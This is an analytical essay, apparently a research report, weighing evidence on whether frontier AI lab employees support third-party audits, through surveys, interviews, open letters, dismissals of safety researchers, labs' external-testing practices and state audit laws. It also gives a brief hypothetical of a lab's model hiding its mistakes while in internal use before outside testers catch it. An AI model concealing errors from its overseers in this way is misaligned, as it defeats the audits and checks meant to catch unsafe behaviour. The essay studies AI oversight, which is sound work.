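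The 89% may also overstate how firm the public's support is, because Verasight reports only four possible answers to that question, two in favor and two against. On other questions, people could say they didn't know, and many did. Asked whether they trusted the US government or the AI company Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Asked who should have the final say in safety disputes between the government and AI companies, 35% weren't sure.

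None of the experts surveyed in 2023 answered "I don't know" when asked about audits. Their opinion is worth more than the public's if they know things the public doesn't, such as what an auditor could find in a model and how a lab might hide it. Such knowledge would be a much stronger reason to listen to them than their nine-point lead over the public in a survey.

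## What is known about lab staff's views since 2023?

No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of frontier lab employees about third-party audits. The best direct evidence still comes from the 25 lab staff who responded to a survey in 2023, all of whom were invited as safety and governance experts. Since then, a nonprofit has opened an anonymous survey of lab staff, academics have interviewed a few of them, and well over a thousand have signed an open letter. Many of those who spoke up want AI to develop more slowly or with stronger safeguards, but few of their public statements are about audits.

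### Why lab staff are hard to survey

AI Impacts can email conference authors because their papers give their names and often their email addresses, but labs don't publish lists of their employees. Without a list, a researcher can't draw names at random, and can't calculate a response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. Professional networking sites would supply some names, but they would miss employees who don't list their jobs online, who may be the most cautious.

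Labs have complete lists of their own staff. But employees might hold back criticism in a survey run by their employer, and the lab wouldn't have to publish results it disliked.

Contracts can also discourage employees from criticizing their company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law would have given him little help, because ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

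An employee could say whether labs should commission audits without revealing any secrets, but explaining why could breach a confidentiality agreement. For example, someone at Larch, the imaginary lab, may want an outside audit of Larch 3 because she knows that the lab skipped half of its own hacking tests. Researchers who don't ask for reasons put respondents at less risk but learn much less.

Leaving out names doesn't fully protect people either. If only one person who joined Larch in 2024 works on biological risks, she identifies herself by giving her employer, specialty and start date.

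At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), a commentary, relays Balesni's account that he lost the company's trust by talking too much to outside safety organizations. OpenAI denies that it has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Whoever is right, OpenAI employees now have a good reason not to answer a stranger's questionnaire about outside auditors.

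*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed silent about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited losing equity.

I wouldn't put much weight on the 82%. "AI workers" could mean people at any company that builds AI products, so the sample may include few employees of frontier labs. The question also covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so an engineer who once let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count.

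### The anonymous staff survey

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is trying to overcome these obstacles with the survey it developed with Coventry University. The core questionnaire takes five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. Respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for, and AIWI tells anyone on a work device or an insecure network to switch before starting. People who would rather talk can book an interview over an encrypted service.

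AIWI must verify that respondents work at one of the six labs without learning who they are. It recruits through "verified entry points", which seems to mean places where it can be fairly sure who receives the link. It also asks trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer, checks for inconsistent navigation through the questionnaire, and removes responses whose details conflict in ways that suggest bad faith.

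These checks would probably catch a prankster but might miss a former employee or a journalist with good sources. AIWI promises not to track IP addresses, which protects respondents but makes it harder to detect one person answering several times.

AIWI's assurances are not entirely consistent. It promises "no metadata collection" in one place but says elsewhere that it monitors "metadata on survey completion". It may monitor only data that can't identify anyone, but employees worried about being identified may still notice the discrepancy.

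Any employee of the six labs can take part, so the respondents will be self-selected. People who have struggled to raise a concern have more reason than others to complete a 15-minute questionnaire about barriers to speaking up. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, has also publicly criticized OpenAI, which may deter employees who think the company behaves well. If 60% of respondents feared retaliation, the share among all staff could be far lower.

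AIWI says it will publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet. The results may not include a figure on audits, which are not among the survey's listed topics, but they could still be useful to auditors. From AAL-2 upward, the levels that Brundage and colleagues propose rely partly on interviews with staff across the company, and an auditor will learn less from those interviews if most employees are afraid to speak.

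### What staff say in interviews

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs and four had previously done so; all 11 of these were research scientists. The sample is small and not random, since ten of the 25 participants came through referrals or the team's professional contacts.

Lab researchers and academics disagreed about whether automating AI research would lead to explosive progress. Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to AI that can do AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The lab researchers said they discussed the subject regularly at work and that their leaders encouraged it. One PhD student said an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

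The lab researchers may be better informed because they see new models first. But some participants pointed out that believers are more likely to join a lab, and that labs want to impress investors.

None of the interview questions was about audits. The interviewers asked which measures might reduce the risks of automated AI research, and whether those measures could do more harm than good. They also asked about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them.

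Participants disagreed about red lines. One lab researcher expected that any limit chosen now would soon look silly, because AI might cross it without much happening. A forecaster at a nonprofit said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the danger that motivated it. For example, Larch can easily measure whether a model scores 80% on a coding test, but people are worried about whether the model can build its own successor.

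Another lab researcher thought it would be "a nightmare" to verify that companies were obeying such rules. Someone who believes this might want very good auditors or expect any auditor to fail.

Transparency was more popular, though it's hard to say by how much. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that almost all participants favored measures based on transparency, but their detailed results report that five participants clearly preferred transparency to red lines. The second statement is much weaker, though both can be true, because a person can like transparency without preferring it to red lines.

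Participants most often proposed mandatory reports on how far labs have automated their research, more visibility into the models that labs use internally, and meaningful human oversight. Mandatory reports differ from audits because they don't necessarily involve outside verification. If a lab reports that AI does a tenth of its research, for example, others can't confirm that unless an outsider checks the logs. Some participants may have wanted such a check, but we don't know how many.

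Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected labs to use models that can do AI research only internally, and a fifth expected labs to release them. The 2023 statement on audits would not cover the models kept internal unless internal use counts as deployment.

In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. She drew on more than two dozen sources.

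Two months earlier, a dozen employees of several labs had described similar worries to The Irish Times for *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Jacob Coxon had just resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. "Jacob took the group chat public," one colleague wrote. Staff were talking in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and six of the dozen said some workers were urging executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed.

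In March 2024 Gladstone AI published a report for the US State Department, based on conversations with more than 200 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* quotes the report's finding that many labs' own technical staff privately considered their security too weak to stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing their technology. Unlike the public, an outside auditor could examine that claim. Gladstone's chief executive told TIME that many of these employees expected to lose their influence over key decisions if they went public.

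Employees therefore seem to say more in private than in public, so counting public statements may understate their concern. But press accounts may overstate it, because journalists look for people with something to tell and contented employees rarely have a reason to contact them. The staff who spoke to The Irish Times wanted a pause and better safeguards, which may or may not involve auditors.

### What open letters can show

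Open letters include many more employees than interviews do, but the signers' views are harder to know. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Its four principles, as VentureBeat lists them, protect employees who raise concerns and don't include outside audits. In September 2024, more than a hundred current and former lab employees urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, which would have required yearly third-party audits, but their short statement didn't mention audits.

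The largest letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Its signers came from nearly a dozen companies. They asked the US government to back international work on tools for engineers and governments that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that these tools are for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary, so a person could sign without wanting to slow down now.

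The request doesn't mention audits, but they might be one way to check that labs comply. An international agreement to slow down would be fragile without such checks, and Brundage and colleagues designed their AAL-4 audits partly to provide them. Signers might have different methods in mind, such as inspectors at every lab or chips that report what they are running without an on-site auditor.

The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list of signers in *Pacing the Frontier* on launch day. It had 1,134 signers, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Readers can try to confirm that a named signer works at a lab, but they have to trust the organizers about the anonymous ones.

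Almost a quarter of the signers withheld their names, although signing looked fairly safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed, as had the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's superintelligence lab. The blogger thezvi noted a day later, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. The anonymous signers may have worked for companies that were less supportive of the letter, or may not have wanted future employers to find their names. The executives' support could also have raised the number of signers, since ambitious employees have a reason to sign what their bosses have signed.

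The petition had 1,224 signatures by then and later reached 1,386. About four-fifths of the signers had signed by the end of launch day. Employees had circulated the petition before launch, so many signers probably heard about it from a colleague. Growth might have slowed afterwards because most people who wanted to sign had already done so, or because others agreed but didn't want to say so in public.

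Wang, herself a signatory, guessed that the 1,386 lab employees who signed the letter made up 8–10% of all frontier lab staff, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. That would put the total at roughly 14,000 to 17,000. There is no sound headcount to check this against, and the share depends heavily on whom we count. Google and Meta employ many people who have nothing to do with AI models, and including even some of them would shrink the share considerably.

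The signatures on a letter give a minimum number of supporters, but they don't measure how many people are opposed or undecided. Suppose 200 of a lab's 2,000 employees sign a letter asking for an outside audit of its model. The other 1,800 may include people who think the audit is a waste of time, supporters who didn't sign because their visas depend on their jobs, people who were on holiday, and people who have never thought about it. Support at the lab could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. If nobody circulated a letter against the audit, we can't compare the number of signatures on each side either.

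If Wang's guess is right, the range for "Pacing the Frontier" is just as wide. Surveying 100 randomly chosen employees would give an estimate accurate to within about ten percentage points, if they all replied. The letter does show that more than a few unhappy researchers want a way to slow down, and that some of the most senior people at the labs do too.

The most direct public request for auditors came from three recently dismissed OpenAI safety researchers, Wang, Balesni and Korbak, who published an open letter about their dismissal in October 2026. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they urged OpenAI to keep its public commitments to embed third-party safety auditors, and not to use the dismissals as a "pretext for stepping away from those partnerships". They also worried that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

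Their view deserves attention because they had experience of outside scrutiny. Korbak, for example, had been a point of contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the attack on Hugging Face, according to Koch. But all three were safety researchers, so their letter adds little to what we know about other lab staff's views.

AVERI, the auditing institute founded by Miles Brundage, has reported donations from people who work at frontier labs. A donation is better evidence of support than a survey answer because it costs the giver money, and AVERI works specifically on audits. However, a few wealthy donors could account for the whole amount. Not donating also reveals little about an employee's views, since someone who thinks audits are useless and someone who has never heard of AVERI would both give nothing.

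## Does staff support put pressure on labs to accept audits?

Staff support could push a lab toward accepting audits, but none of the surveys described so far shows that it has, because they recorded opinions and didn't track what employers did next. Labs have other reasons to accept audits, including new laws and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

### From an opinion to a change of policy

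The argument that staff support puts pressure on a lab depends on five claims:

1. Staff favor audits.
2. They care enough to act, by objecting, leaving or refusing to join.
3. The lab's leaders know this.
4. The action would cost the lab something.
5. The lab changes course because of that cost.

The percentage of staff who support an audit in a survey doesn't show how much pressure they put on a lab, because it counts every employee equally. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 people at Larch, the imaginary lab, say in a survey that they want an outside audit of Larch 3, but none of them would do anything more about it. Larch can ignore them. Now suppose only 20 people want the audit, but they include most of Larch's experts on dangerous capabilities, and all 20 threaten to join a competitor. Larch would probably take these 20 more seriously.

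The best evidence that staff favor audits is still the 2023 survey, in which 24 of 25 hand-picked lab experts supported them. These experts may be hard to replace, which would give them more influence than most groups that small. Engineers who train the models may be just as hard to replace, but we don't know what most of them think about audits.

Employees have acted on their worries about AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he objected to a race to build systems that might be impossible to control. He wasn't asking for audits. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade, but he also wrote that he thought Anthropic was trying its best. The two had similar fears but judged the same employer differently,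 so we can't infer from employees' level of worry how many would leave, let alone how many would leave over an audit.

Lab leaders almost certainly know that many of their staff are worried, since some leaders signed "Pacing the Frontier" too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. But his statement also weakens the case that staff pressure matters, because if he came to this view by himself, he might favor outside checks even if no employee had asked for them.

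It's much harder to find out how much ignoring staff would hurt a lab. We would need to know how many people have left a lab, or turned down a job there, because of its policy on audits. Labs may have some of this information from exit interviews and rejected offers. Employees who own shares in their lab have a financial reason not to push too hard for audits, because an audit that delays a profitable model costs them money too.

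Employees have changed a lab's policy at least once. OpenAI backed down in 2024 after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement and the press reported it. But changing a contract is easier than giving auditors access to a model for months, and the press coverage may have mattered more than the loss of one researcher.

Other efforts have failed, including the lab employees' September 2024 statement supporting California's SB 1047, a bill that included yearly audits. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic's chief executive cautiously supported it after the company helped shape the final version. OpenAI had announced its opposition in August, and the employees' statement didn't change its position. The index also mentions employee dissent at Google DeepMind over military contracts,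 but the company later sought defense work it had once ruled out.

These disputes show that staff sometimes get their way, but none was mainly about external testing, so we can't infer from them how often staff would succeed in a dispute about auditors.

### Did the policy come before the support?

A lab's plan to commission audits might have led its staff to support them, rather than staff support leading to the plan (reverse causation).

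Schuett and colleagues based their 50 statements partly on what labs already did or planned to do, and partly on published proposals and conversations with experts. Their example of a planned practice is third-party model audits, which OpenAI had announced before the survey. Nearly all the lab staff agreed with the statement based on this plan, and the researchers presented the result as encouragement for labs to "follow through".

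Some OpenAI staff may have supported audits because the company planned them, so it is risky to argue that OpenAI planned audits because its staff wanted them.

We can use the survey's other statements to partly test whether lab staff were mostly endorsing their employers' policies. If so, they should have been less enthusiastic than outsiders about practices their employers lacked. Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that any lab had an internal audit team, a board risk committee or a chief risk officer. Lab staff rated only one of the three, internal audit teams, lower than academics did. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence that lab staff weren't simply being loyal to their employers.

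The Google DeepMind respondents weren't defending any known audit policy of their own company either, though OpenAI's announcement could still have influenced them.

Staff pressure may also have worked before the survey. Safety researchers at OpenAI may have argued for audits in 2022 and helped persuade their leaders to announce the plan. Alternatively, outside experts may have persuaded both the researchers and the executives. We can't tell which happened from a survey conducted after the announcement.

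### What labs do now

The Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. It sent them a questionnaire in April 2026, and five answered. The institute campaigns for mandatory audits, and two of its seven reviewers, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, also responded to the 2023 survey, so I rely mostly on what the companies reported and less on the grades.

This table shows what the index reports about testing by outsiders before a model's release. A "helpful-only" model is a version the company hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests.

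| Company | Outside testing before release? | Most access given to testers | Who controls publication of the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Helpful-only model without filters | Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release results |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Model with safety filters off | The company publishes its own summary |
| Anthropic | Yes | Pre-release versions, including the model's full reasoning | Testers may publish after company review |
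| Meta | Yes | Helpful-only model without filters | Not specified |
| Z.ai | No | None | Not applicable |
| xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | Did not answer | Unknown | Unknown |

Some of the testers behind the "yes" answers don't meet the questionnaire's own definition of independent testers, which is organizations with no financial or governance ties to the company. Google DeepMind answered yes but also said that it pays its testers. OpenAI listed only METR and the American and British government institutes as having no financial ties to it. Both companies say that payment never depends on the results. Payment doesn't prove bias, since accountants also take money from the companies they audit.

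The longest continuous access any outsider had before release was between two and three weeks, at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Brundage and colleagues think even their most basic kind of audit takes a few weeks to a few months.

Most of this work is external evaluation. The index has a separate indicator for whether independent experts check a company's own dangerous-capability evaluations and the conclusions it draws from them. Such a check is much closer to an audit, and the index lists "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies.

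Three years after experts almost unanimously endorsed audits before deployment, the index records no mention of an independent review for any of the labs' flagship models. Each entry covers only one model, which for Anthropic was Claude Opus 4.7, so labs may have had reviews that these entries don't cover. METR, for example, has reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, and the index also lists Anthropic's commitments to third-party audits.

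OpenAI also said that outsiders finished their tests only after many of its teams had begun using the model. If Larch did the same, its researchers could use Larch 3 to write code for weeks before any outsider discovered that the model hides mistakes. Meta said that its external tests came before broad internal use.

Four companies gave METR access to internal models for its 2026 Frontier Risk Report. This access matters because a check that begins shortly before release can miss what a model does inside the company.

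Even if all lab employees and chief executives wanted audits, there might not be enough auditors to do them. OpenAI said that METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it had limited capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a broader pilot covering loss of control and the automation of AI research.

xAI had answered the questionnaire for the December 2025 index but did not answer this one. We shouldn't assume that the four silent companies do no external testing, since some may just dislike the institute or its questions. However, a company that is proud of its outside testing has a good reason to describe it.

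### Voluntary and mandatory audits

A lab that invites testers voluntarily can stop inviting them, and staff support for audits may not prevent that. In a similar case, most of the lab respondents in 2023 supported pausing development if a model proved sufficiently dangerous. The Future of Life Institute reports that by 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. If those respondents still supported pausing, their support wasn't enough to protect the pledges.

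In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company over a longer period and might notice problems that a three-week test would miss. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. These promises are the closest the two labs have come to what the 2023 respondents wanted, and may go beyond it. But they are still promises, and by early October three dismissed OpenAI researchers were publicly urging the company not to back out.

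An Illinois law, SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must be competent in frontier AI safety and can't have a financial interest in the developer. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the outcome. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the law. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

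The Illinois audit differs from the one that experts endorsed in 2023. Once a year, the auditor checks whether a company has met its legal duties concerning its own safety framework, whether or not the company is about to release a model.

Suppose a lab called Larch commits in its framework not to release a model that can break into a well-defended network on its own. An auditor finds that Larch followed this policy when it released its latest model, so Larch passes, even if outside experts think the policy should also have covered biological weapons. The auditor might usefully catch Larch breaking its own rules, but may have no power to tell Larch that the rules are too weak.

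Other rules require less or allow more exceptions. When large developers deploy a new frontier model, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require them to summarize the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A lab that used none could presumably comply by saying so. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it must have independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as an existing one or the company can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort.

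The California and New York bills originally included audit requirements. The San Francisco Public Press reports that late amendments to SB 53 removed third-party audits after technology lobbyists complained that early drafts were too restrictive. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, says the bill lost its audit requirement because the industry refused to accept that requirement, according to *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*.

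The legislators behind these laws are also asking for faster voluntary action. A California Senate press release describes a letter in which they urge leading companies to negotiate an agreement that third parties would verify. They stressed that the agreement would not replace legislation.

### Did OpenAI oppose mandatory audits?

In September 2026, Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states.

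The Massachusetts proposal is part of a large economic development bill that is mostly unrelated to AI. The Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights* describes an early version that would only have set up a commission to consider whether to require auditors. The Senate passed the bill on 23 July 2026 (Massachusetts Senate, *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI*, 2026).

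The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* would require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they had complied with the law. They would also have to update a report on catastrophic risks at least every 180 days and compare the new level of each risk with the previous one.

Press accounts describe the proposal as more demanding. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that developers would have to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess whether their models could cause a catastrophe. The two descriptions may refer to different versions or parts of the proposal. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes the proposal as an attempt to create the strictest state safeguards in the country.

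PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supports the bill, while OpenAI's policy executives wrote to Massachusetts lawmakers to object. They recommended annual third-party audits like those in Illinois and warned that "fragmented oversight" across the country would be an "unhappy result".

I think the record supports only part of Bores's charge. OpenAI opposed the Massachusetts proposal and asked for something less demanding, but it also endorsed SB 315 and recommended that Massachusetts copy it, so it didn't oppose every audit mandate. Both states' texts include a yearly compliance check, so the Massachusetts dispute seems to be mainly about whether outsiders should assess the models themselves, and how often. That makes the disagreement more important, because assessing a model is closer to what the 2023 respondents had in mind.

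OpenAI's earlier record gives Bores a stronger case. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, it listed third-party evaluations among the requirements it thought would hinder innovation. The Future of Life Institute also reports that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman helped found Leading the Future, a political group that had raised more than $125 million and opposes "burdensome regulation", including mandatory safety testing before release. OpenAI says it doesn't directly fund any such group. Bores has a personal stake, because Leading the Future has targeted him.

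In its response in Axios, OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, admitted that it had no such policy yet. The response does not address the charge about audits, since a company could publish excellent incident reports and still lobby against audits.

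The Massachusetts debate was still going on in October. State senator Barry Finegold, who helped lead work on the bill, argued at an Axios event that AI regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in with safeguards (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). Anthropic's logo was on the event's backdrop.

### Other reasons to accept audits

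A lab that accepts an audit after its employees ask for one may have done so for another reason. Each explanation in this table makes a different prediction about when labs would change and which would change most.

| Explanation | When would labs change? | Which labs would change most? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pressure | Soon after objections or departures | Those whose key staff object and could easily leave |
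| Law | When a bill is likely to pass or a deadline is near | Those the law covers, whatever their staff think |
| Customers | Before large contracts or renewals | Those selling to cautious buyers, such as banks and hospitals |
| Insurers | When a policy is up for renewal, or after costly lawsuits | Those that need insurance to cover large claims |
| The incidents of July 2026 | After July 2026 | Those whose own models caused harm |
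| Rivals' conduct | Soon after a competitor acts | Those competing for the same customers and recruits |

The law explains some of what labs have done. The Future of Life Institute observes that five companies published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But Anthropic and OpenAI supported SB 315 before it became law, while a trade association representing Google and Meta opposed it. All four companies faced the same bill, so the bill itself can't explain their disagreement.

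The July incidents came too late to explain the external testing in the table of company practices or OpenAI's support for SB 315, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. They could explain the promises to host embedded evaluators, but "Pacing the Frontier" came out at the end of July, and Coxon resigned a few days before Amodei made his promise. So much happened in about two months that the timing fits staff pressure and the incidents about equally well.

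Competition could explain why Altman matched Amodei's promise, but not why Amodei made it. Competition can also make labs less careful. The institute's reviewers complained that safety frameworks let companies relax their rules if competitors don't follow similar ones. A lab might therefore accept an auditor because its rival has one, then stop the audits if the rival stops its own.

Customers may put less pressure for audits on companies that give away their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work. Mistral told Axios that its customers decide how to deploy its models and can add their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). A bank that runs its own modified version might want an audit of that version and care little about an audit of the original. To show that customers were behind a lab's decision, we would need evidence such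 as a contract that required an audit.

Insurers now have more reason to take an interest in audits, because families are bringing more wrongful-death cases against AI companies, including OpenAI and Google. But an insurer could raise its prices or refuse to cover such claims without asking for an audit.

Public criticism might also push labs to accept audits. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, though he has an interest in believing this. If he's right, staff may still add to the pressure, since employees who want more outside testing could cite a poor grade to support their case.

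Differences between labs are also hard to interpret because the same choice by a lab's leaders could explain both a weak safety team and a lack of outside testing. The institute's reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and the index found no description of external testing for the company's flagship model, Grok 4.1. We would expect this if safety staff push their employers to bring in outside testers. But a chief executive who doesn't see the point of a safety team probably won't see the point of outside testers either.

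Anthropic supports the Massachusetts proposal and OpenAI opposes it, even though employees of both companies have warned about the dangers of AI and leaders of both signed "Pacing the Frontier". This makes it harder to argue that staff opinion drives company policy. Staff at the two companies may disagree about audits in ways that nobody has measured, but differences in business strategy or in their leaders' political views could explain the split just as well.

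Staff may have more influence over how a lab carries out an audit than over whether it has one. If Illinois law requires Larch to hire an auditor in 2028, Larch's executives will still choose the firm, and Larch's employees will still answer the auditor's questions. Employees who want the audit to succeed could show the auditor the relevant logs, while those who think it a waste of time could do the legal minimum.
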